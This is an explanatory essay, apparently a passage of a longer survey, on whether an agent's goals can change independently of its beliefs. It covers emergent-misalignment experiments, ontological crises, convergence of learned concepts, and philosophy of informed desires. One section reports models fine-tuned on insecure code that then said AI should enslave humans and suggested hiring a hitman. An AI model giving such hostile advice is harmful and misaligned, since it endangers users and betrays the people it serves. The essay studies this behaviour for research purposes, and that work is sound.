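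This is almost the reverse of the experiment with the rats. The researchers changed one of the model's beliefs, and it chose different means to what looked like the same end, such as helping a user program an oven. We would expect this if the model's goals and beliefs were separate. But Slocum and colleagues didn't measure whether its preferences had also changed, so the result is only weak evidence of separation. A better test would be to ask the model to choose between unrelated outcomes, as in *Utility Engineering*, before and after the training.

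### Narrow training that changes broad behaviour

Other researchers have trained a model on one narrow task and found that its apparent values changed. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without any warning. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of such answers was about 50 per cent. Models trained this way have said that AI should enslave humans and have suggested that someone fed up with their husband hire a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this effect "emergent misalignment".

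In a control experiment, researchers trained another model on the same insecure code but added a reason for it to the request, for example that the user wanted it for teaching. That model didn't become broadly misaligned. Both models learned to write the same code, so knowing how to write it can't be enough to change a model's values. In the first model, a willingness to harm the user seems to have spread. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model's values are connected to one another than that they are connected to its knowledge.

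*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, suggests that the training brings out a character the model had already learned to imitate. The researchers used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, and they named the feature that most pushed the original model towards misalignment the "toxic persona". In the model's original training data, quotations from morally questionable characters activated this feature most strongly. If this explanation is right, wants and beliefs might change together, because a character usually has both. A villain, for example, may want other people to suffer and also believe that they deserve it.

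*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers a different explanation. Models can learn to behave badly only on the training task, but training tends to make them behave badly in general because that solution is more stable and efficient.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is more local than either explanation suggests. Before any harmful training, they measured how closely a model's internal activity on each of 822 prompts resembled its average activity on the training examples. After the training, another AI scored the answers for evilness from 0 to 100. The weaker the resemblance, the less evil the answers tended to be. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 would be a perfect relationship, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

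They found no such pattern when they told a model to play an evil character, which counts against the idea that the training simply switches the model to an evil persona. Training examples written as requests for advice caused much more misalignment than examples with the same content written as code.

They also did not find a single "misalignment direction", meaning a pattern of internal activity that is the same in every misaligned model. The directions they found after training on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, the model became more misaligned.

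The AI judge's scores correlated at only about 0.6 with human judges' scores, so the measurements are rough. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that a model's internal activity before the training could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Small features of the data can also matter a great deal. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

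How a model's answers change after harmful training depends on the subject and format of the question. If the training had changed a goal stored in one place, we would expect the answers to get worse wherever that goal was relevant. This suggests that a model's apparent goals are partly entangled with how it represents the topic. However, Betley and colleagues describe the misaligned behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, so these experiments may be better evidence about a model's habits than about its final goals.

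### Looking for the goal itself

A few researchers have looked more directly for a goal inside a model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model that had to reach a target square on a grid. Probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, including its own position and the target's. When the model reasoned before moving, its internal activity contained less information about the map and more about the next move. An agent that wanted to avoid the target would need the same map, so the map alone doesn't show that the model wants to reach the target.

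To test whether a model uses such a representation as a goal, researchers have to change it and see what the model does. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) applies this approach to OpenVLA, which controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. The researchers trained a probe to identify, from the model's internal activity, which of several tasks it was carrying out. They counted the task as the one whose goal condition the robot first satisfied for five steps in a row, or until the attempt ended. They also used "patching", which copies activity from one run into another, and "steering", which pushes activity in a chosen direction.

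If such an edit made the robot pursue a different goal but left its ability to find and grasp objects intact, that would be good evidence that the model stored the goal apart from those skills. It would still be unclear whether the edit had changed what the robot wanted or what it believed its instructions were, because if the robot's only final goal was to follow instructions, either change would produce the same behavior.

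## Whether a goal survives a change in the concepts it is stated in

Even if researchers found a goal stored in one place inside an agent, the goal would be stated in the agent's ontology, the set of objects and concepts the agent uses to describe the world. Learning can replace that ontology, and the agent then has to work out what its old goal means in the new one. De Blanc (2011) calls this an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

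Suppose a man wants to be happy in old age and thinks of himself as a soul that will last all his life. He then comes to doubt that anyone has a soul. He could decide that he cares about whoever will have his memories, or about whoever will have his body. Ordinarily the choice makes no difference, because the same old man will have both. But if a machine could copy his memories into a second body, the two goals might require different actions, and his original wish doesn't determine which he should adopt.

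People who never believed in souls have a similar problem. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai points out that our everyday picture of the world treats the self as a basic object, so a selfish person can just give special weight to whatever is labeled "SELF". A model of the world as particles has no such label, and an agent using that model would need a detailed description of itself to be selfish.

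Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a machine built to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers know about atoms but not what atoms are made of, so its model of the world treats carbon atoms as basic objects, and it measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms bound to exactly four others. Carbon atoms are actually made of smaller particles. If the machine can consider only worlds built from basic atoms, it will explain the results of quantum experiments by supposing that a gigantic computer, itself made of basic atoms, is simulating quantum physics. It will then try to make diamonds in the world outside that imaginary computer.

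A more sensible machine would start counting nuclei with six protons instead. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines carbon this way, but physicists may one day replace the concept of a proton too. The same problem could arise without any new physics if the machine found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal by what the machine senses, since its sensors can stay the same while its theories change. But a machine whose goal was to see diamonds could meet that goal by looking at pictures of them.

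### De Blanc's method

De Blanc proposes translating the old utility function into the new ontology. The method assumes that the agent has the same senses and possible actions in both models, and that each model has a finite number of states.

1. For each model, write down how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and how likely the agent is to observe each thing in each state.
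2. Choose a map from new states to old ones. It can be uncertain, so that a new state counts as one old state with a probability of 0.7 and another with 0.3. Choose a second map from old states to new ones.
3. Test whether the models predict the same results of actions. Start with a new state, translate it into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back. Compare this with what the new model predicts directly. Then do the same starting from the old model.
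4. Test in both directions whether the models also predict the same observations.
5. Add up all the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and search for the pair of maps with the smallest total.
6. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it might count as, weighted by their probabilities.

De Blanc tried this on a robot that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and then learns that there are five. The robot can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The second column of the table shows the best map from ten runs of the search. The third column uses de Blanc's goal of standing at the right end. The last column uses a different goal, being as far right as possible, with old utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

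| New square | Counts as | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is to be far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old square 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | old square 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | old square 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | old square 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | old square 4 | 1 | 3 |

For the first goal, the method gives the obvious answer that the robot should stand at the right end. For the second, it ranks the squares correctly but spaces their values unevenly, which changes the robot's attitude to risk. In the old corridor, the robot was indifferent between a middle square and an even chance of the squares on either side. It now prefers an even chance of squares 3 and 5, worth 2.25 on average, to square 4 for certain, worth 2. Nothing it learned about the corridor seems to justify this change.

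De Blanc's claim that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original holds at the ends but not in the middle, where new square 3 is translated back to itself with a probability of only about 0.28. De Blanc presents the method as an ad hoc first attempt, and it takes far too much computation for large ontologies.

### When two maps fit equally well

Suppose a robot's old model contains two rooms, A and B, which look exactly alike. The robot can stay where it is or move to the other room, and its goal is to be in A. Its new model describes the rooms as two arrangements of particles, P and Q, which also look alike. The two models make the same predictions whether A is mapped to P and B to Q, or A to Q and B to P. But the robot's goal becomes being in P under the first mapping and being in Q under the second.

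Compromising between the two perfect maps doesn't help. A map on which P has an even chance of being A or B fits worse than either of them, because the robot can no longer predict that staying put will leave it in the same room. If the robot instead averages the utilities from the two perfect maps, both rooms are worth 0.5 and it has no preference between them.

The method has this problem because de Blanc requires it to ignore the names of states and use only the structure of the models. A robot that was standing in A when it changed models could break the tie by matching A to the room it was in. The man whose memories a machine has copied may not be able to break the tie this way, because both of the resulting people would remember being him.

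### The pointers problem

John Wentworth describes a closely related difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People infer most of the things they care about, such as trees and other people's happiness, rather than observing them directly. Statisticians call such things "latent variables". A woman may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be happy, although she will never find out whether he is. Her goal concerns his actual happiness, not her estimate of it. But the friend she has in mind is also an object in her model of the world, and some objects in people's models match nothing real. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy.

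Suppose a machine that can predict everything perfectly has the goal of helping a person. If it uses the person's model of the world, its predictions will be wrong wherever that model is wrong. If it uses its own model, that model may contain nothing that corresponds to the inputs of the person's utility function. Accurate prediction doesn't solve this, because the machine also needs a way to translate between the person's model and its own.

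The machine could try to avoid translating by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. But if she ranked a world low only when she noticed a mass grave in the news, the machine might learn that she prefers mass killings to go unreported.

A goal can survive the discovery that its object doesn't exist. In a discussion of *Which Values Are Stable Under Ontology*, one commenter compared losing faith in God to a child coming home to find that his mother hasn't baked the cake she promised. The child still likes cake, but the world contains less of what he wants. Similarly, someone who cares about ghosts can keep her goal and find that there are no ghosts to help. It is harder to tell whether a goal survives when something real partly fits the old concept, as memories and bodies partly fit the idea of a soul.

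### Finding the nearest real counterpart

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes that when something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default value that other thing in the same way. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky thinks it is more sensible for them to say they have found out what heat is, and to go on preferring warm summers to cold winters, than to despair because heat is not a basic part of the universe.

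Sometimes the nearest counterpart to an old concept is the wrong replacement for it. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had decided that they valued caloric. Yudkowsky suggests they should go back to their original feelings about warmth and attach those to the motion of particles. They shouldn't look for the fluid most like caloric and start valuing electricity.

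Opposition to slavery came partly from a belief in souls that God created equal. If we threw out every moral view with a factual mistake anywhere in its history, we might lose that one too. Yudkowsky lists several rules for deciding which views to keep but doesn't choose between them. He also accepts that an agent that stopped valuing warmth altogether would be just as consistent as one that came to value the motion of particles. The proposal is therefore advice about how to resolve a conflict, and the facts alone don't require anyone to follow it.

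Wei Dai hopes for a general procedure that an agent could use to move from any ontology to any other. Such a procedure might solve several ethical problems at once, including what selfishness and pain amount to in a world of particles. But Dai thinks there may be no such procedure, because evolution put our ordinary picture of the world together haphazardly. Dai also doubts that losing faith in God is a good precedent, since giving up gods changes much less of that picture than moving to a world of particles does. Dai thinks that at present people mostly keep their old ontology and consult physics only when they need it.

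Such a procedure could be neutral if each new ontology only added detail to the old one, because an agent could then translate its goals without distorting them. But physicists have often replaced old concepts with new ones that don't correspond to them. Taylor's objection that any rule for choosing the least distorted translation expresses a preference applies in those cases.

Carbon-14, for example, forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but each atom has two extra neutrons and is heavier. The diamond-making machine counts carbon-14 as carbon if it measures nearness by chemical behaviour, but not if it gives enough importance to weight. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person once we think of people as collections of mental abilities, only some of which chimpanzees have.

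People with nearly identical values can also translate them into new concepts differently. Ngo's *Science-informed normativity* (2022) imagines two people who both think coercion is wrong, and who learn to see the mind as made up of parts that put pressure on one another. One decides that coercion is wrong only when it is done to other people. The other starts to object to forcing himself to do things, and gives in less to his sense of duty.

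Taylor is right that the new facts don't settle such cases. But many measures would give the same result for the right-hand end of the corridor, and for an ordinary diamond. The choice of measure matters most in borderline cases, though a powerful machine might create a great many of those. If it filled a galaxy with carbon-14 diamonds, the choice of measure would determine whether that counted as a success or a waste.

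### Whether different learners reach the same concepts

If different minds tend to form the same concepts, translation may usually be easy. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can be sure that its concept translates into another's. In their setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as two separate regions of a gas in a sealed container. Their concepts may differ, but each one's must explain everything the two regions have in common. Alice can be certain that her concept is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, exactly when she could also work out her concept's value from either region alone.

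Temperature approximately meets this condition. We can find it by measuring either region, and once we know it, the details of one region give us almost no further information about the other. The condition is necessary because Bob's concept might be the complete state of the first region, or of the second, so Alice's concept has to be recoverable from each region.

The theorem also allows for small errors. Suppose Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats the process. She will usually get the same result both times. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias will on average have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side comes up more often, compared with 1 bit for a single fair toss.

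A goal that involves a concept like temperature may survive a change of theory. In one of de Blanc's examples, a machine has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms, and then it learns quantum physics. If the old and new theories agree about the relevant observations, the machine can find temperature in the new theory even if atoms are no longer basic. But some things people value may not correspond to a concept that can be found again in this way. A person's character might be such a concept, since we can recognise it on many separate occasions, but it wouldn't tell us which of two copies of the person was the original.

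Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that concepts converge in practice. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out the thing it refers to. The best-known claim about convergence in artificial networks is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the idea that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow.

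*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging to. They also disagree about how much the networks share. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) cites a finding that different networks represent the same items as most alike, but that most of the apparent similarity in their overall geometry disappears. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), networks do share large-scale relationships, but the convergence weakens as the test requires distances to match more closely. For example, two networks might both represent a wolf as closer to a dog than to a chair, but differ in how much closer.

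*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, provides the most sceptical evidence. On one common measure of similarity (maximum 1), trained models scored 0.612 and models with random settings scored 0.864. The random models had learned nothing, so their similarity must have come from their shared design. A high score is therefore poor evidence that trained models have common concepts, although they may still have them. The trained models were also most alike in how they processed their input, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed.

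De Blanc's agents need models that predict the results of their actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such models as largely unexplored. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) concludes more cautiously from earlier work that models trained for similar tasks sometimes show some convergence.

Even strong convergence among capable models would leave part of the problem unsolved, because an agent in an ontological crisis has to translate its goals from a worse model of the world into a better one. If models become more alike as they improve, a weak model may have less in common with a strong one than two strong models have with each other.

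### Which forms of orthogonality are affected

The weak orthogonality thesis is almost unaffected by the objection in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) that some utility functions don't correspond to anything in physics. The thesis covers only goals that an agent could work out how to pursue, which already excludes goals such as making ghosts happy. For other goals, a designer could include a rule for translating them into new concepts.

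The strong form is more vulnerable because it allows for no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. A machine that wants a certain temperature may need little help to keep its goal through a scientific revolution, while one that wants diamonds needs a rule on whether they can contain carbon-14. A defender can count that rule as part of the goal, and it would take only a few lines of code. This defence is weaker for goals that would need new rules with every change of concepts, especially if nobody could write them in advance. Taylor treats such changes as support for the obliqueness thesis, since more intelligent agents tend to change their concepts more.

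The claim that any goal can be combined with any body of knowledge is the hardest to defend. Someone who knows that there are no souls can still wish that there were, but she can't plan to look after her own. A man who knows exactly what will happen to his memories and his body can't plan for a future in which the two are separated until he decides which of them he meant by "me".

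## Whether learning more reveals an agent's goals or replaces them

When the man in Williams's example learns that his bottle holds petrol instead of gin, he still wants a gin and tonic and changes only his view of how to get one. The future parent in Bostrom's example is different because she expects to value her child for its own sake only once she has it. By then she will also know far more about what being a parent is like. Perhaps that knowledge will have revealed something about her, or parenthood will have given her a new goal.

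Whether learning reveals a person's goals or replaces them matters if her true goals are what she would want if she knew more. What her better-informed self would want can show what her goals already are if learning reveals them, but if learning replaces them, that self may have different goals, as a well-informed stranger might.

### Knowing several lives at once

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. To choose between lives, the informed self has to know vividly what each would be like, but living one life can make it impossible to appreciate another. For example, someone who has already kissed many people can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like.

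Sobel thought the most plausible way round this was for the informed self to live each life in turn, forgetting the previous ones, and to recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life alongside hundreds of others may be very unlike living it, so she might still misjudge it. The process might also drive her mad. We can't just stipulate that she stays sane, because anyone who could might be too unlike the original person to advise her. She might also look down on the original person's life, as we might on our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the original person would be better off dead.

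A 2013 essay that crazy88 co-wrote about Yudkowsky's proposal suggests replacing the single adviser with a parliament of many versions of the person. These versions would have developed from different starting points along different paths, and they would vote and trade with one another. Nobody would need to live several lives or lose any memories, but no member could compare her life with all the others from experience. Choosing the members at random could also produce a mostly mad parliament, if most of the possible lives would drive the person mad.

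The parliament is a reasonable way to estimate what someone values, which is its only purpose in the essay. It works less well as a definition, because different voting rules could give different results. The members might also look down on the original person's life. They would know how much she enjoys an ordinary good day, but they might not give that enjoyment as much weight as she does.

### An adviser who cares about different things

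Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what is good for someone has to connect with what she cares about, and that a fully informed version of her may care about different things. Norlin (1995) illustrates this with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, her informed self would have to feel for them. If the woman herself can't feel for them, she may not care what this kinder self recommends. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate would want her to.

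In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's motives include her ideals about what kind of person to be. If the blunt woman wishes she were more considerate, then her kinder self's advice appeals to something she already cares about. This answers Rosati in many ordinary cases, but not if the woman is happy to be blunt.

Rosati also doubted that a fully informed self is possible. We can compare liquorice ice cream with peach because eating one doesn't change our tastes. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness is different, because each choice encourages some feelings and stifles others. To fully appreciate both lives, an adviser would have to change so completely between them that she might have no settled character from which to prefer either.

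Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also points out that both of her objections assume "full information" means everything there is to know. If it meant everything the person herself is capable of knowing, she would remain recognisably the same person and wouldn't need to have several first kisses. But this narrower reading would limit how much the account can correct. If the blunt woman is incapable of understanding how her friends feel, her informed self won't understand it either and will see no reason for her to stop.

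### The order in which someone learns

Don Loeb and others have worried that the result could depend on the order in which a person learns things. Suppose a student works in a hospice and then reads a persuasive book about economic growth. He may judge the book by what he saw in the hospice and decide to become a nurse. If he had read the book first, he might have seen the hospice as an example of how badly society uses its resources and gone into government, even though he would have ended up with the same information.

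Some evidence suggests that order affects even experts. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected both their judgements about the dilemmas and the general principles they later endorsed.

A defender of informed preferences could count only the wants that survive in nearly every order of learning. This resembles Yudkowsky's rule that an AI should be more cautious when it can't predict what someone would come to want. The student's wish to help people would count, because he has it at the end of both paths, but his choice of career wouldn't. The defender would have to give up the idea that there is always a fact about what someone would want if he knew more, but that seems a reasonable concession.

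### Why anyone's desires need correcting

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked the more basic question of why we should improve a person's desires before using them to determine what is good for her. We repair a watch because there is a correct time, which the watch can get wrong. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, we would have no such reason to repair it. Similarly, Enoch sees no reason to improve a person's desires first if those desires make things good for her. Anyone who wants to improve them seems to assume that some things are good for her whatever she desires, and that better desires would detect them.

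*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) defends informed desires against this objection, although Sobel thinks they face other serious difficulties. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a researcher might have her clean her palate between flavours, so that she reacts to the ice cream and not to her toothpaste. The researcher needs no opinion about which flavour she *ought* to like. The relevant facts are about what each option is like. If someone wants a thing only because she has a false picture of it, in a sense she doesn't want the thing as it really is. Sobel concludes that people who think desires make things good have a reason within their own view to prefer informed desires. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, by Enoch, rejects this answer.

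Sobel's answer is convincing for ice cream, because tasting it doesn't change the taster's palate. But someone who tries heroin learns what it is like and also acquires a craving for it. If she still wants the drug when she is accurately informed, the reason may be what she has learned or what the drug has done to her. Sobel's account needs a way to tell these apart, and the same problem arises for the new parent.

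Donald Hubin's approach keeps a person's actual final goals and corrects only her beliefs about how to achieve them, so it doesn't rely on informed desires. If she gets what she wanted and is disappointed, Hubin takes this as a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. The approach easily handles the case of someone who wants to drink petrol because he thinks it is gin, since it corrects that belief. For the future parent, it implies that the love she would later feel for a child gives her no reason to have one, unless she already wants something that the love would bring her.

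### Choosing among improvements

In accounts of this kind, the idealized person may be not only better informed but also calmer, more consistent or more imaginative, and these improvements can conflict. Suppose a woman's brother asks her for money. She would refuse after a calm weekend but agree after vividly imagining him losing his home, even though she knows the same facts in both cases. If we say the calm decision shows what she really wants, we have already taken a view about how much sympathy should count.

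Letting the agent choose which version of herself to trust may not help, because she may be torn about that too, or choose a way of thinking that protects her from evidence she dislikes. We also can't leave the choice to her improved self without first deciding what counts as an improvement. The improved self's approval of the process that produced her doesn't show that the process improved her. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing, because it led to more paperclips.

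A better proposal is to improve a person in small steps, with her approving each one before she takes it. This would stop the brainwashing at the start. She could still drift gradually, approving each of a hundred steps toward an outcome that would have horrified her at the beginning. We can also hope that different reasonable procedures would mostly agree. Very few of them would lead an ordinary person to devote her life to counting grains of sand. Where they disagree, she has to decide what to value, because there is nothing more for her to find out.

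### Experiences that change a person

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes two ways an experience can transform someone. It can teach her something she could learn only by having it, and it can change what matters to her. Becoming a parent may do both. If so, a woman deciding whether to have a child can't work out how much she would value it by imagining it, because she doesn't yet know what being a parent is like.

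A woman deciding whether to have a child could ask people who have children. Sobel notes that we ask locals which restaurants are good without feeling that their advice is alien to us. To apply expected utility theory, she needs only credences about how good having a child would turn out to be, and she can form these without picturing the outcome, because parents' reports are evidence about it.

This deals with her ignorance but not with the change in her values. Suppose she now gives a life with a child a utility of 4 and a life without one a utility of 6. If she has a child, the utility she gives to life with the child will rise to 9. If she doesn't, her values will stay as they are. She should remain childless according to her present values (6 against 4), but have a child according to the values she would have after each choice (9 against 6). She could know all these numbers in advance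 and still not know which values to use.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed taking a weighted average of a person's values at different times. If the woman gives equal weight to her present and later selves, having a child scores (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 9) = 6.5 and remaining childless scores 6. If she gives her later self a weight of only 0.3, having a child scores 5.5. She still has to choose the weights, and the sum makes sense only if a 9 for her later self means as much as a 9 for her present self. Paul suggests she instead ask whether she wants to discover what she would become.

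### Refining values

Some changes of value are less dramatic and look more like learning. *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, by Alex John London and Aydin Mohseni, extends Jeffrey's decision theory to cover them. The extension relies on acts in Jeffrey's theory being propositions, which the agent can always divide further. She *refines* an act when she divides it into versions she hadn't considered before and works out how much she wants each.

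Suppose a woman assigns a utility of 6 to visiting her sister and 5 to staying at home. She hasn't thought about whether they would spend the visit walking or shopping. She expects to find that one is worth 8 and the other 4, but doesn't know which. If she visits without thinking about it, she is equally likely to do either, so the visit is worth 6 on average, but if she thinks first, she can choose the activity worth 8.

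London and Mohseni prove that refining one of her best options always raises the expected utility of her best choice if four conditions hold:

1. The value she gives the act now equals the average value she expects to give it after refining it. She can expect to change her mind about the act, but not in any particular direction. They call this the "Refinement Reflection Principle".
2. She is genuinely uncertain about what she will find, so the versions will almost certainly differ in value.
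3. Deciding to think isn't itself evidence about anything else.
4. Thinking costs nothing.

The proof relies on the fact that the better of two unequal options is worth more than any mixture of them. If thinking uses time or other resources, the agent should stop when the next refinement would use resources worth more than she expects to gain from it. For example, if she expects successive refinements to add 2, 1 and 0.5, and each uses resources worth 0.8, she should stop after two.

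Refining an act can also make it unnecessary to weigh one value against another. Someone who must tell a friend that his play is bad may feel torn between honesty and kindness. If she thinks about how to tell him, she may find that talking to him privately and offering practical suggestions would be as honest as a blunt remark and kinder than a polite lie. London and Mohseni prove that this can happen if the agent's uncertainty allows for such an option, but they can't guarantee that one exists.

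The main theorem measures the gain by the values she has afterwards, so it assumes that those are the right ones. Suppose that instead of thinking, the woman took a pill that was equally likely to make her love walking and dislike shopping, or the reverse. Her average expected value for the visit would still be 6, and after taking the pill she could still choose the version worth 8 to her. The calculation would still show a gain of 2, although the pill taught her nothing. The theorem shows that finding out her values is worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether thinking revealed her values or replaced them.

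### Refining what two people want

London and Mohseni also consider an arborist and a baker who discover a rare orange. At first, any gain for one seems to be a loss for the other. Then they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so they can both do better by dividing the orange that way.

They prove a more general result about people whose interests seem directly opposed. If one of them refines an act, both can expect to gain, provided they settle on the equilibrium with the best overall outcome and the refinement's effects on each of them are independent. The result doesn't apply to games such as chess, where the rules keep the players' interests opposed however carefully they think.

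London and Mohseni's theorem about bargaining uses the Nash solution, which chooses the division that maximises the product of the two people's gains over making no deal. They conclude that both people can expect to gain from distinguishing the parts of a resource if the two may value those parts differently. They reason that both people benefit when the product rises, but the product can rise without both benefiting.

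Suppose the arborist values fruit and rind equally but has almost no use for more than half of either, while the baker wants only rind. Half the fruit and half the rind are each worth 0.5 to the arborist, and all the rind is worth 1 to the baker. The Nash solution then gives approximately these results.

| Division | Arborist | Baker | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before they distinguish the parts: half the orange each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
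| After: arborist gets the fruit and a quarter of the rind | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |

The product rises but the arborist loses. If both of them were nearly certain that reflection would reveal these tastes, the arborist should expect to lose from it. The theorem therefore needs a further condition. For example, neither person can lose if making no deal has zero utility for both of them and each person's utility rises in proportion to their share of each part.

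London and Mohseni's results concern people who work out more precisely what they are already committed to, which they distinguish from transformative experiences. The future parent violates the first condition if she values having a child at 4 now and expects to value it at 9 later. Raising her present value to 9 would satisfy the condition, but she would be adopting her later self's values before she had any reason of her own to do so.

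### What happens when people deliberate

Studies of deliberation show that people's views change after they learn about an issue and discuss it, but these studies usually measure opinions about policy, which depend on beliefs as well as final goals. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend reading balanced briefings, questioning experts and discussing subjects such as immigration and health care in small groups. James Fishkin and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most.

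Christian List and colleagues (2013) found a different kind of convergence in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. After similar discussions, more people ranked the options as though they were all using the same scale, such as one from low to high spending. Each of these people had a favourite point on the scale and liked options less the further they were from that point. People who agree in this way about what a choice involves can still want opposite things.

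Both results could occur without any change in final goals. Two voters who want good health care for their families may move closer in their views because they have learned what a policy would cost. But they may also care more about each other after three days of conversation. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a second group the facts without the conversation, then asking both groups to choose between outcomes whose consequences are fully stated.

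### Telling discovery from replacement

These arguments suggest several tests for whether someone has discovered a goal or acquired a new one. The table applies four of them to the man with the petrol and the woman who becomes a parent.

| Sign of discovery | Learning that the bottle holds petrol | Coming to love the child |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier goal explains the change | yes: he wanted gin | partly: she may have wanted a family, but not this child |
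| The person didn't expect to value the thing more, or less, after learning | yes | no: she predicted that she would value the child more |
| The earlier self would accept the process as a way of finding out what she wants | yes | depends on the person |
| The change would reverse if the information proved false | yes: he would drink if the bottle held gin after all | usually no |

None of these tests is decisive. The pill that gives someone a random taste for walking or shopping passes the second test. A man who dreads every party and then enjoys it fails that test if he can predict that he will enjoy it, although he seems to be making the same mistake about himself each time. The third test depends on the earlier self's judgement, which may be poor.

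The fourth test separates the two cases best. The man's unwillingness to drink depends on his belief about the bottle. A mother's love may begin with a belief that the child is hers, but if she learned years later that the hospital had given her the wrong baby, she would probably still love the child she had raised, because her love no longer depends on that belief.

Paul could reply that some knowledge can't be reversed in this way, because the mother can't un-know what it is like to love a child. She may also have discovered, for example, that she had always liked looking after people. But she couldn't have had a hidden love for a particular child who didn't yet exist. She seems to have gained a goal rather than discovered one, even if she keeps all her old ones. An adviser who wanted to respect the goals she had before deciding could tell her that she would probably come to love the child,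 but shouldn't tell her that she already wanted one.
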